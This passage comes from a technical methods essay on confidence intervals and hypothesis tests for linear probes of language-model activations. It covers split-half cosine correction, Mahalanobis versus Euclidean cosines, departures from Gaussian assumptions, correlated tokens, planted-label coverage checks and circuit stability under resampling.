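where a and b label the halves. Any shrinkage that only changes the vectors' lengths cancels. If a penalty also turns the direction, the result is the cosine between the penalised targets.

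Averaging over many random splits makes the estimate more precise, but the spread across these overlapping splits isn't a standard error. The table gives calculated results for the isotropic model with a separation of 3σ, after averaging over many splits. Both probes estimate the same direction, so the corrected cosine should be 1.

| Examples per class | Cosine between halves | Cosine between two full probes | 95% range of the corrected cosine |
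|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.61 to 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.99 to 1.01 |

With 100 examples per class, the correction removes the bias but leaves a wide range. It becomes useless when the separation falls to σ, because the estimate of ‖w‖² then has a mean of σ² and a standard deviation of 1.8σ². The estimate is negative in 29% of samples, which leaves the corrected cosine undefined. When the estimate is positive but close to zero, the corrected cosine can be very large. I would report a corrected cosine only if the split-half inner product for each probe is at least three standard errors above zero. Values above 1 should stay as they are, because capping them would bias an average over many pairs of concepts.

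### An interval for a match with a fixed direction

For a unit vector a fixed in advance, the cosine between a and w is aᵀw/‖w‖. The debiased ridge estimate gives an interval for the numerator, but we also need one for the length ‖w‖.

Janson, Barber and Candès (2015), in *EigenPrism*, construct such an interval for linear regression with fewer labels than dimensions. It does not require sparse weights or a known noise level, but it assumes Gaussian noise and independent Gaussian inputs of unit variance.

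1. Compute the singular value decomposition X = UDVᵀ of the activations and rotate the labels to z = Uᵀy.
2. Let λᵢ be the i-th squared singular value divided by d. The expected value of zᵢ² is λᵢ‖w‖² + s², where s² is the noise variance.
3. Choose weights cᵢ that add up to 0 and for which Σcᵢλᵢ = 1. The noise then cancels, and Σcᵢzᵢ² is an unbiased estimate of ‖w‖².
4. Among all such weights, a convex program finds those with the smallest bound on the variance. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that bound.

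The method works because noise contributes equally to every zᵢ², while the signal contributes more where λᵢ is large. In simulations with 10,000 dimensions and 100 to 10,000 labels, coverage was never below 95%. With 5,000 labels, the intervals were only about 5% wider than those from a Bayesian model with the right prior.

With very few labels, the λᵢ are all close to 1, and Janson and colleagues prove that no method can then reliably separate signal from noise. For a label with variance 1, d = 4,096 and a true squared length of 0.5, the interval is about 0.5 ± 0.2 with 1,000 labels and 0.5 ± 0.9 with 200 (calculated here).

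In the earlier ridge example with 1,000 labels, and with a fixed direction whose true cosine is 0.3, the 97.5% intervals are 0.14 to 0.28 for the contrast and 0.52 to 0.85 for the length. Using the 97.5% level for each makes it safe to combine them into a 95% interval for the cosine. Dividing the extremes gives 0.17 to 0.54. The raw cosine between the ridge probe and the fixed direction would average only 0.10, which is outside this interval.

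With correlated activations, the coverage of the interval for the Euclidean length ‖w‖ can drop sharply if the concept direction lies along a few principal components, which is plausible for a probe. If the covariance Σ is known, replacing X with XΣ^(−1/2) fixes the coverage, but the interval is then for the signal strength γ = √(wᵀΣw) instead of ‖w‖.

### An interval for a probe's own alignment

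We can fit ŵ on one set of labels, scale it to unit length, and treat it as a fixed direction when analyzing a second set. The second set then gives the same kind of interval for the cosine between ŵ and w, whichever method we used to fit the probe. If the ridge probe in the example has a cosine of 0.34 with w, a second set of 1,000 labels would give an interval of about 0.20 to 0.59.

Janson and colleagues use the same split to construct a confidence interval for the distance ‖ŵ − w‖. They subtract the probe's predictions from the second set of labels, and the residuals follow a linear model with weights w − ŵ.

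Bellec's observable adjustments estimate the own alignment without a second set, but they give only a point estimate, so I would still use the split to report an interval.

### Two concepts with sparse weights

If only a few weights are nonzero, as might happen with autoencoder features, existing software can compare two regressions directly. *SIHR*, by Rakshit, Wang and colleagues, describes an R package for linear and logistic models. The package's InnProd() function gives a confidence interval for w₁ᵀw₂, QF() for a squared length, and LF() for a fixed contrast.

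InnProd() starts from a lasso fit for each concept. The error of the product ŵ₁ᵀŵ₂ is

ŵ₂ᵀ(ŵ₁ − w₁) + ŵ₁ᵀ(ŵ₂ − w₂) − (ŵ₁ − w₁)ᵀ(ŵ₂ − w₂).

The first two terms are errors in contrasts along ŵ₂ and ŵ₁, so the method removes them with the usual debiasing step. It does not remove the product of the two errors, but adds a small term τ/min(n₁, n₂) to the variance to allow for it.

The ignored term is small only when the weights are sparse, and for dense weights it can make up most of the true value. For example, if both lasso fits set every weight to zero, the correction terms are also zero, so the estimate is zero however closely the true directions align. For dense weights and a known covariance, it is better to take the inner product of two debiased ridge vectors fitted to separate samples. In the ridge example with 1,000 labels per concept, if the lengths of the true weight vectors were known,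 this method's estimated cosine for two perpendicular directions would average 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.14 (calculated here).

Intervals can be wide even when the weights are sparse. One of Rakshit and colleagues' examples has two regressions, with 200 and 260 observations, and each has 120 inputs and ten nonzero weights. The true inner product is 1.6, and the narrowest of the three intervals that the package prints is 0.74 to 2.49. The true lengths multiply to 2, so the true cosine is 0.8, but even if we knew the lengths, the interval for the cosine would run from 0.37 to above 1. In practice, the researcher also needs intervals for both lengths and has to combine them with the interval for the inner product.

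### Testing for zero alignment

Noise multiplies the true cosine, so a true cosine of zero stays at zero on average. A test for zero alignment therefore doesn't need the attenuation correction, only the right standard error. For probes fitted to separate samples, the variance of ŵ₁ᵀŵ₂ is

w₁ᵀV₂w₁ + w₂ᵀV₁w₂ + tr(V₁V₂),

where V₁ and V₂ are the covariance matrices of the two fitted vectors. For mean differences, the researcher can estimate V₁ and V₂ from the spread within each class.

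In the worked example with 100 examples per class, this test has an 80% chance of detecting a true cosine of 0.44, which would produce an observed cosine of only about 0.04. At this sample size, a failure to reject is very weak evidence against alignment.

For a direction fixed in advance, the test of zero alignment is simply the test of whether the contrast aᵀw is zero.

### Testing for full alignment

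Any noise lowers the observed cosine, so a value below 1 is not evidence that two concepts have different directions. The right comparison is with the cosine between two independent probes of a single concept at the same sample size.

A shuffle can provide this comparison. We subtract each dataset's average activation and pool the examples, keeping their "yes" and "no" labels. Then we repeatedly reassign the examples in each class to the two datasets at random, refit both probes and record the cosine. If the real cosine is lower than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the datasets differ. The difference might be in the noise or the strength of the signal rather than in the direction, though, because the shuffle assumes that the two datasets have the same distribution after centring.

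The SIHR package has a function, Dist(), for the squared distance between two weight vectors. It tests whether the vectors are equal in both length and direction, so it should reject equality for parallel vectors of different lengths. The result can also depend on the allowance τ. In one example where the true distance is 0.34, the p-value is 0.033, 0.055 or 0.111 for the three default values of τ. A researcher should choose τ before seeing the results.

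To claim that two concepts share a direction, the lower confidence limit for the corrected cosine must exceed a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.9. A test's failure to find a difference is not enough. In the isotropic model, when the directions are identical, the one-sided 95% lower limit averages only 0.67 with 100 examples per class and 0.97 with 1,000.

### Why random directions are the wrong baseline

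Two probes fitted to the same network don't have random directions, even when their labels are meaningless. Papers often still compare the cosine between probes with the cosines between random directions, which have a standard deviation of 1/√d. At d = 8,192 this is 0.011, so a cosine of 0.05 can look highly significant even if the labels are meaningless.

The errors in fitted weights inherit the correlations of the activations. If both error vectors have covariance V, the cosine between them has a standard deviation of about

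√tr(V²)/tr(V).

This equals 1/√d only if V is the same in every direction. Otherwise it is 1/√d_eff, where d_eff = tr(V)²/tr(V²) is an effective dimension. For mean differences, V is proportional to the covariance of the activations, which a few components often dominate.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimension (d_eff) below 100 for activations in a space of 8,192 dimensions. If d_eff is 100, the cosine between mean differences fitted to two sets of random labels has a standard deviation of 0.10, so it falls outside ±0.2 about 5% of the time. Under the random-direction baseline, a cosine of 0.2 would be 18 standard deviations from zero.

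A better baseline is to shuffle one probe's labels, refit it and compute its cosine with the other probe. Repeating this gives a null distribution that reflects the real activations and fitting method. The p-value formula is the same as in the label-permutation test.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) used both this baseline and disjoint halves in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. In their theory, a language model's final representation is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of human-interpretable concepts, so a logistic probe for one concept should align with that concept's mean difference and not with those of other concepts.

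They tested this on 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as "accept" and "accepts", in Llama and Pythia models. Most concepts have 50 to 100 pairs. They computed the cosine between every mean difference and every probe. The resulting 27 × 27 table should have values near 1 on the diagonal and low values elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues first fitted the mean difference and the probe weights to the same word pairs, so shared noise could have raised the alignment on the diagonal of their heat maps. In a later check, they computed the mean difference from one half of the pairs and fitted the probe to the other half. They also fitted probes to permuted labels. They conclude from heat maps that reusing the data did not produce the diagonal alignment, and they found the same pattern with several random splits. They don't report p-values.

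The high values on the diagonal are good evidence, because noise would have lowered them. The low values elsewhere are weaker evidence, since noise also produces low values. One concept, linking pronouns to possessives, has only four word pairs, which leaves two for each half. Also, the change from "accept" to "accepted" is the sum of the changes from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accepts" to "accepted", so these three directions can't all be perpendicular to one another.

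### Euclidean and Mahalanobis cosines

The ordinary, Euclidean cosine counts every activation dimension equally. The Mahalanobis cosine weights them by the covariance Σ of the activations:

w₁ᵀΣw₂/√(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂).

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores over inputs with covariance Σ. If the probes disagree along a direction in which the activations barely vary, the correlation hardly changes.

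Suppose 100 dimensions have variance 1 and the other 3,996 have variance 0.0001. Two probes have the same weights on the first 100, with squared length 1, and each has independent noise of squared length 4 on the rest. Their Euclidean cosine is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.20, but their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.9996. They score every input almost identically but would steer the model in very different directions.

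Ying and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis and Euclidean cosines on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained logistic probes on separate datasets of true and false statements, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and added datasets in which the model lies. They then tested each probe on the other datasets. The Mahalanobis cosine between the training probe and the test dataset's own probe, with Σ taken from the test data, explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the Euclidean cosine. The Euclidean cosine was near zero for most pairs of probes, including the definitions and empirical facts probes, even though the definitions probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

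In simulations with 500 to 1,000 dimensions and five input distributions, some with very heavy tails, the Mahalanobis cosine had an R² of 0.957 to 0.999, compared with 0.012 to 0.553 for the Euclidean cosine.

Ying and colleagues leave the explanation of this close fit to future work, but algebra explains part of it. If the test dataset's probe is the least-squares one, w₂ is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means on the test data. Then w₁ᵀΣw₂ is proportional to w₁ᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀), which is the gap between the classes in the transferred probe's scores. Dividing by √(w₁ᵀΣw₁) expresses that gap in standard deviations, which mostly determines AUROC. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore nearly a restatement of how well the probe transfers. The algebra is exact for discriminant probes, which the simulations used. The high R² confirms that this cosine is the right one for questions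 about detection, but it does not establish a shared mechanism.

The Mahalanobis cosine is also easier to estimate for a fixed direction a. With a linear model for the label, it equals

Cov(aᵀx, y)/(√(aᵀΣa) γ).

An ordinary interval works for the numerator, as it does for a pattern, and EigenPrism supplies the interval for γ when Σ is known.

Mahalanobis cosines are still attenuated, because they do not down-weight noise in the high-variance directions. The split-half correction works the same way if every inner product includes Σ. The cosine between two fixed vectors also depends on Σ, so it changes with the test population.

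Neither cosine shows whether some third direction would work for both concepts. If two concepts have perpendicular directions, each with a class separation of 3σ, the direction halfway between them classifies either concept with 86% accuracy when the other is held fixed, compared with 93% for the concept's own direction. Similarly, Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on the five truth types had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, but a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one.

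They also report that the directions for sycophantic lying and other falsehoods are less aligned in chat models than in base models. For two Qwen models, this difference appeared only when they raised the regularisation strength from 0.0001 to 1. The penalty changes both the direction being estimated and the noise in the estimate, so comparing cosines between models requires a split-half estimate for each model under each penalty.

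### Alignment with the wrong property

These methods all concern the direction that the labels define, which might represent a correlate of the concept instead of the concept itself. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from correlates. They used 148 object concepts in an image classifier, with 50 positive and 50 negative training images per concept.

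For each concept, researchers trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 of its false positives, which were images the probe labelled as containing the object when they did not. They then trained a new probe to separate these false positives from the original negatives. None of the new probe's training images contained the object, yet it detected the concept in new images with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The mean cosine between the two probes was 0.62. For comparison, probes for the related concepts "sink" and "toilet" had a cosine of 0.44.

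Some of the overlap that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute to spurious correlations comes from the design itself. Both probes use the same negatives, and this shared noise alone would give two mean differences a cosine of 0.5 if neither had any signal. The false positives were also selected for their high scores on the ordinary probe. In the isotropic model, a negative example with a high score has noise pointing along the probe's weights, so a new probe trained on such examples would partly recover the same direction even if no correlate existed. The figures of 0.62 and 74% are therefore best read as upper limits on the part of the overlap due to correlates.

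Comparing probes trained on split halves can't detect a confound that both halves share. If horses in the labelled images usually stand on grass, both probes learn to respond to grass too, and their cosine can be close to 1.

Separating a concept from its correlates requires different data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a sycophancy probe on replies to users who state a belief. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the user is right and the model honestly agrees. A probe that detects only agreement gets those examples wrong, so including them shifts the target from agreement towards sycophancy.

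## Checking the guarantees on real activations

The guarantees for every interval so far depend on assumptions about the inputs, and network activations violate several of them. Some violations barely matter, while others cut a 95% interval's coverage to half. A researcher can find out which kind applies by generating labels from real activations with known weights and counting how often the intervals contain those weights.

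### What each method assumes

| Method | Independent examples | Gaussian inputs | Bounded covariance spectrum | Correct link | Sparse weights | Penalty fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-permutation test | Yes, or shuffles that respect groups | No | No | No | No | No, if each shuffle repeats the tuning |
| Contrast of a mean difference | Yes | No | No | No | No | No penalty |
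| Bootstrap of least-squares weights, δ of 10 or more | Yes | No | No | No | No | No penalty |
| Corrected unpenalised logistic fit | Yes | Yes | Yes, for SLOE | Yes | No | No penalty |
| Debiased ridge | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the proofs | Only for the length | No | Yes |
| Debiased lasso | Yes | Light tails are enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knockoffs, conditional randomisation | Yes | Any correct model of the inputs | No | No | No | No |
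| Split-half alignment | Yes, between halves | No | No | No | No | Yes, and the same in both halves |

The spectrum is the set of variances along the principal components, and "bounded" means that the largest and smallest stay within a fixed ratio of each other as d grows.

| Assumption | What breaks without it |
|---|---|
| Independent examples | Intervals are usually too narrow, because n overstates the information in the sample |
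| Gaussian inputs | The corrections for bias and noise use the wrong constants, which hurts large contrasts most |
| Bounded spectrum | A few directions dominate the averages in the formulas, and contrasts that touch quiet directions get very wide intervals |
| Correct link | Lengths and probabilities are wrong, though the direction often survives |
| Sparse weights | Many small weights add up to a bias that the interval ignores |
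| Penalty fixed in advance | The interval leaves out the variation from tuning, and a penalised target moves with λ |

### Why errors can look Gaussian when activations do not

Much of the theory in the table covers only Gaussian inputs. The result of Vilucchio and colleagues on non-convex losses, for example, also needs independent inputs of equal variance. But some of the theory's predictions hold far more widely. Gaussian universality means that replacing every activation vector with a Gaussian one of the same mean and covariance, while keeping the true weights and the rule for drawing labels, would not change the probe's error in the proportional limit.

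*Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Saeed and Montanari, 2022) proves this for the training error of a wide class of models, including non-convex ones. The inputs must have light tails, and the weights must lie in a "domain of Gaussianity", a set of vectors w for which the score wᵀx of a new input is close to Gaussian. If the coordinates of the activations are independent, any w that spreads its weight over many coordinates qualifies, because its score is a sum of many small contributions.

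One of their counterexamples shows why the condition matters. Every activation is −1 or 1, and the loss is zero when the score is exactly −1 or 1. A unit-length w with all its weight on one coordinate then has zero loss on every example. With Gaussian activations and enough examples per dimension, no unit-length w has a loss close to zero.

The result is not obvious, because the fitted weights depend on the training examples, and the scores on those examples are generally not Gaussian even when the activations are. Saeed and Montanari need further conditions for test error, and a convex loss with a strongly convex penalty, such as ridge, meets the main one. In their simulations with 200 examples and features from small random neural networks, the errors were close to those for matched Gaussian inputs.

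None of this guarantees that an interval for one weight is valid. Training and test error are averages over all d weights, so one weight can be far off with little effect on them. In the earlier ridge example with 1,000 labels, the standard error of a coordinate was 0.031. Shifting one estimate by two standard errors, or 0.062, would cut the coverage of its interval from 95% to 48%. Moving the probe's own weight by the same amount would raise the probe's test error only from 0.940 to about 0.944. RAPTOR's check on real embeddings compared accuracies, so it has the same limit.

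*A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators* (Louart, 2026) comes closer to justifying a confidence interval. It shows that, with a ridge-type penalty, a contrast aᵀŵ fixed in advance is approximately normal in the proportional regime if its variance doesn't vanish too quickly. The inputs must be independent, but they need not be Gaussian or have the same distribution.

Three gaps remain for a probe.

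- The normal distribution is centred on the estimator's own average and not on the true contrast. In the ridge example, that average was 0.08 along the true direction, where the truth was 0.71.
- The loss must curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Logistic loss flattens out for confident predictions, so it doesn't qualify. Squared loss on labels coded −1 and 1 does, because (y − wᵀx)² equals (1 − y·wᵀx)², which has the form the theorem requires.
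- The error bound is too loose to use. Louart's abstract and main theorem state different rates, and with 1,000 labels both exceed 100,000 before multiplying by an unknown constant. The distance they bound can't exceed 2.

In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of open problems in the field, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) list moving beyond Gaussian inputs in the proportional regime among the main directions for future work. They also warn that a method can estimate well and still give invalid statements of uncertainty.

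### Where the Gaussian approximation fails

*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that often go by the same name in the literature. The claims are that the error matches the Gaussian prediction, that the score of a new input is Gaussian, and that the fitted weights are Gaussian. The error can match the Gaussian prediction even when the score of a new input is not Gaussian.

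They approximate the score of a new input x by

μ\*ᵀx + α\*z,

where μ\* is the average of the fitted weight vector over repeated samples, z is standard normal and α\* measures the noise in the weights. The noise term is Gaussian because it sums many small errors. The other term keeps whatever shape the activations have along μ\*, so the score is Gaussian only if μ\*ᵀx is. Their derivation extends the Gaussian min-max comparison to other inputs, and that extension is a conjecture. It also assumes that the fitted weights are approximately Gaussian.

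This is a problem for probes because a good probe points in the direction where the activations are least Gaussian. If two equally common classes lie 3σ apart, the distribution of activations along the line between them has two peaks.

In a simulation with 30 two-humped inputs and 50 examples, Yaakoubi and colleagues found that the Gaussian prediction of test error was right for squared loss, even though the scores were not Gaussian. The prediction failed when they mixed absolute error into the loss, and also for a classifier of handwritten MNIST digits. They show that the test error of ridge regression depends only on the mean and covariance of the inputs when the labels follow a linear model. This kind of theory therefore suits ridge regression better than logistic probes, although yes/no labels follow a linear model only approximately.

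High-dimensional Gaussian vectors with standardised covariance all have nearly the same length, but real activations may not. Elliptical inputs, which are Gaussian vectors multiplied by a random scale factor, have the same covariance as Gaussian ones but varying lengths. Their scores in every direction follow a mixture of narrow and wide bell curves, so they have no domain of Gaussianity. Louart's theorem doesn't cover them either, because its main condition requires the variance of the length to stay bounded as d grows.

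The effect on an interval can be large. In the ridge example, with 1,000 labels on 4,096 uncorrelated activations, multiplying each activation vector by 0.71 or 1.22 with equal probability leaves the covariance unchanged. But the debiased estimate of the contrast along the true direction now averages 0.63 instead of 0.71 (calculated here). The bias is 0.074 before rounding, and the standard error along the true direction was 0.037. The estimate is off by two standard errors on average, so a 95% interval would contain the truth only about half the time. Contrasts whose true value is zero stay centred on zero.

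The bias arises because the probe fits long vectors more closely than short ones, so the training residuals of long vectors shrink more. Long vectors also contribute most to the correction term. Dividing by n − df, where df is the degrees of freedom of the fit, corrects for the average shrinkage, so it recovers only 88% of what the fit missed.

*Spectrum-Aware Debiasing* (2023) traces such errors to the degrees-of-freedom correction, which implicitly assumes that the eigenvalues of XᵀX follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, as they do when inputs are independent and have equal variance. The paper builds the correction from the actual eigenvalues instead. In the example above, this amounts to dividing the ridge weights by df/d, which brings the average back to 0.71 (calculated here). The method assumes that rotating the activation space would not change the distribution of the data, but real activations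 have preferred directions.

One way to check for non-Gaussian activations without labels is to compute xᵀΣ⁻¹x/d for each centred activation vector x, with Σ estimated from separate text. For Gaussian activations with d = 4,096, the values have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.022. In the elliptical example, each value would be 0.5 or 1.5. If the values vary widely, the very strongly penalised version of the debiased estimate is safer, because it doesn't need Gaussian inputs.

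### What activations look like

The best-known way that real activations depart from a Gaussian distribution is that a few coordinates have extreme values. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) examined BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four early transformers with 768 dimensions per layer. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

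Such coordinates dominate cosines between activation vectors. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones. When they removed three from the last layer of GPT-2, the new cosines explained 23%. But when they set the coordinates that dominated the cosines to zero, they found that these did not dominate the models' predictions.

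*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to token frequency in the training text. Token frequencies are extremely skewed, so activations that track them would be too. The size of these coordinates then depends on the mix of words in the sample, which is another reason to take labelled and unlabelled text from the same source. Both papers studied models that are now several generations old, so researchers should repeat the measurement on the model they are probing.

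An uncentred coordinate with a mean of 180 acts as an intercept, and several of the formulas assume a mean of zero. Standardising gives each coordinate a mean of zero and a variance of one. In Timkey and van Schijndel's experiments, it also brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity. But it doesn't change the shape of a coordinate's distribution, including any skew, or its correlations with other coordinates.

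Newer models still have a few dominant directions of variance. Ying and colleagues report an effective dimension of under 100 for activations with 8,192 dimensions, which implies that the largest principal component has at least 82 times the average variance (calculated here). A ridge probe can learn such a direction from a few hundred labels and learn almost nothing about the low-variance directions, so the single ratio δ = n/d doesn't describe either kind of direction well.

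Activations can also depart from the assumed distribution by forming clusters. Cai and colleagues (2021), cited by Timkey and van Schijndel, found isolated clusters after reducing activations to three dimensions. If text on law and text on sport form separate clusters, the distribution along any direction that separates the topics has two humps, and a model that fits each cluster may not fit the pooled data. A histogram of aᵀx over unlabelled text shows whether a particular contrast has this problem, but finding no problem in one direction is little evidence about the others.

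### Tokens and prompts that are not independent

Tokens from one document share a topic and an author, and prompts from one template share most of their words. Suppose a sample has n examples in groups of m, and all examples in a group have the same label. If any two examples in a group have a correlation ρ in their noise along a contrast, the effective sample size for a mean difference is

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

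The table shows the result for 1,000 tokens, 20 from each of 50 documents. The last column is the coverage of an interval that treats all the tokens as independent.

| Correlation within a document | Effective sample size | Coverage of the naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 840 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 45% |
| 1 | 50 | 34% |

A correlation of ρ = 0.1 reduces the effective sample size by two thirds, though it is easy to overlook in a plot. Taking more tokens from each of the 50 documents would hardly help, because the effective size cannot exceed 500 at this correlation.

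For a fixed contrast, we can average aᵀx within each document and compare the 25 "yes" averages with the 25 "no" averages. The ordinary two-sample interval then accounts for the correlation within documents, so we don't have to estimate it. The same approach works for the strongly penalised debiased estimate, except that we average the products (aᵀΣ⁻¹xᵢ)yᵢ within each document.

Grouping reduces the variance when each group contains both labels equally often. Whatever the examples in a group share cancels in the difference, so the variance is 1 − ρ times that of independent examples. With minimal pairs and ρ = 0.5, 100 pairs give the same precision as 200 "yes" and 200 "no" examples from unrelated texts. Treating the members of a pair as independent would make the interval too wide.

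The correlation also differs between directions. Topic may be nearly constant within a document while grammatical number changes from word to word. A sample therefore has no single effective size to substitute for n in δ.

In *Universality of High-Dimensional Logistic Regression and a Novel CGMT under Dependence*, Mallory, Huang and Austern (2025) extend Gaussian universality to such samples. They prove that, for ridge-penalised logistic regression on data made up of small groups of dependent examples, training and test error depend on the inputs only through their covariances, including those between examples in a group. If examples are dependent but uncorrelated, the existing theory for independent data applies unchanged. This condition is unlikely to hold for tokens from one document, because their shared topic makes their activations correlated.

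Paraphrasing each labelled prompt also creates groups of dependent examples. Mallory and colleagues analysed this kind of data augmentation using idealised transformations. Test error fell substantially when the transformations matched a fully known symmetry of the problem, but the benefit could be negligible when the symmetry was only partly known. They don't construct intervals for weights, so a researcher who adds paraphrases should still count each original prompt as one unit.

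### Label errors

Random label errors mainly reduce statistical power. Flipping 10% of the labels at random in a balanced dataset shrinks both the mean difference and the least-squares weights by 20%, so detecting a small contrast with the original power takes about 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many labels.

Label errors that depend on the text also change the target's direction. Suppose half the texts are long, length is unrelated to the concept, and annotators wrongly mark 20% of the long "no" texts as "yes". Only 5% of all labels are wrong, but the target becomes 91% of the concept's mean difference plus 10% of the difference between long and short texts. If length separates the activations five times as far as the concept does, in a perpendicular direction, the target rotates by 29 degrees (calculated here). More labels from the same annotators would only narrow the interval around the wrong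 vector. Carefully relabelling a random subset can show whether errors concentrate in one kind of text.

### Planting labels with known weights

A researcher can test coverage directly by keeping the real activations and inventing the labels.

1. Collect a large pool of activations, say 100,000, from the same source as the labelled examples. Set a separate part aside for estimating Σ, because using the pool itself would make the covariance look better known than it is.
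2. Choose a true weight vector β and a contrast a, and scale β so that the score βᵀx has a realistic standard deviation γ.
3. Draw n examples, where n is the number of real labels. If the real sample contains whole documents, draw whole documents.
4. Label each example "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^−(βᵀx + b)), with b chosen to match the real class balance.
5. Run the complete procedure, including standardisation and the choice of λ, and record whether the interval contains the target.
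6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with new examples and new labels, and count.

The target has to match the method. For a corrected logistic fit, the target is aᵀβ, however the activations are distributed. For debiased ridge regression, it is the best linear predictor, and the mean difference has its own target. A researcher can compute these last two targets over the whole pool by using the known probabilities in place of labels, which removes label noise.

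SLOE, or the debiased vector's length after subtracting its noise, gives a better starting estimate of the signal strength γ than the real probe's accuracy. That accuracy should not be used, because a probe trained on few labels performs well below the best possible one (about 60% against 85% in the ridge example). Trying half and double the estimate shows how much the result depends on γ.

The contrast must be nonzero in at least one run, because in the elliptical example the intervals would look fine for every zero contrast and fail for the one along β. It also helps to plant several vectors, such as a probe direction fitted to other labels, a vector concentrated on the leading components and a vector that avoids them.

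A researcher who has only the n labelled activations can hold them fixed and redraw the labels. This is very fast for ridge regression with a fixed λ, but it leaves out the variation from drawing new activations.

In a close precedent, *Spectrum-Aware Debiasing* tested a principal-components-regression version of its method on inputs from six real datasets, including image, financial and socio-economic data. Good results on those inputs may not carry over to activations from layer 14 of a language model.

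### How many repetitions to run

With R repetitions and true coverage c, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of √(c(1 − c)/R). The table gives the number of repetitions needed for an 80% chance of detecting true coverage below 95%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level and a normal approximation.

| True coverage | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 53 |
| 90% | 185 |
| 93% | 1,030 |
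| 94% | 3,930 |

About 200 repetitions are enough to distinguish 90% coverage from 95% most of the time, and 340 raise the chance of detecting the difference to 95%. With 500 repetitions, the measured coverage of an exact 95% method would usually fall between 93% and 97%. Testing ten contrasts in each repetition takes little extra work, but the contrasts share the same examples, so 200 repetitions with ten contrasts give less information than 2,000 independent repetitions. Pooling the contrasts could also hide a failure in one of them.

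The average error and average width are worth recording along with the count. If the intervals are centred correctly but too narrow, the problem is the standard error. If they are off-centre, as in the elliptical example, widening them would only hide a bias that grows with the contrast.

A check with planted labels can't detect faults that the planting removes. Planted labels follow a logistic curve exactly, contain no annotation errors and depend on the activations only through one score. They are independent given the activations, while errors in real labels from the same document may be correlated. A researcher can add some of these faults, for example by flipping labels or adding a random shift to every score in a document. But passing the check still doesn't show that the real labels define the intended concept, that the pool represents the right population or that the network uses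 the direction.

If a large labelled dataset exists for a similar concept, researchers can check the intervals against real labels. With 60,000 labels, for example, they can compute the target from the full dataset, then count how often intervals from random samples of 1,000 contain it. For a mean-difference contrast, the error in the full-sample target is about an eighth of the error in each sample's estimate, so it barely affects the count. This check reflects the real link between activations and labels, as well as real label errors, but it cannot detect errors shared by all 60,000 labels.

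### Circuits under resampling

Probes are easier to check this way than circuits, for which researchers usually have no known answer to plant. Méloux and colleagues instead measured how stable circuits are. They extracted circuits from GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three simple language tasks. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

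| What changed between runs | Average Jaccard index | Shared part of two equal-sized circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling of the inputs | 0.561 | 72% |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.790 | 88% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 89% |

The last column is calculated from the index. Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are sensitive to sampling noise and more robust to changes in the prompts. But the bootstrap is meant to imitate new datasets, and here it produced much more variation than new datasets did. If the datasets were of similar size, the bootstrap overstated the instability, as the pairs bootstrap does for least-squares weights when labels are few. Part of the gap in the last row may also come from the tasks, because Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for only two of the three.

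In some cases, the choice of method mattered more than the data. On a task about comparing years, changing how the search combined scores and intervened on the model produced a circuit with a Jaccard index of only 0.086 with the reference circuit. Sampling noise in the individual scores can't explain such a large difference. In GPT-2 small, the exact importance of a connection had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean, so an average over 100 inputs would have a standard error of about 5%.

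Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. In their results, even circuits from entirely new datasets averaged slightly below 0.8. Like a stability score for a probe's direction, the Jaccard index here measures agreement rather than accuracy.
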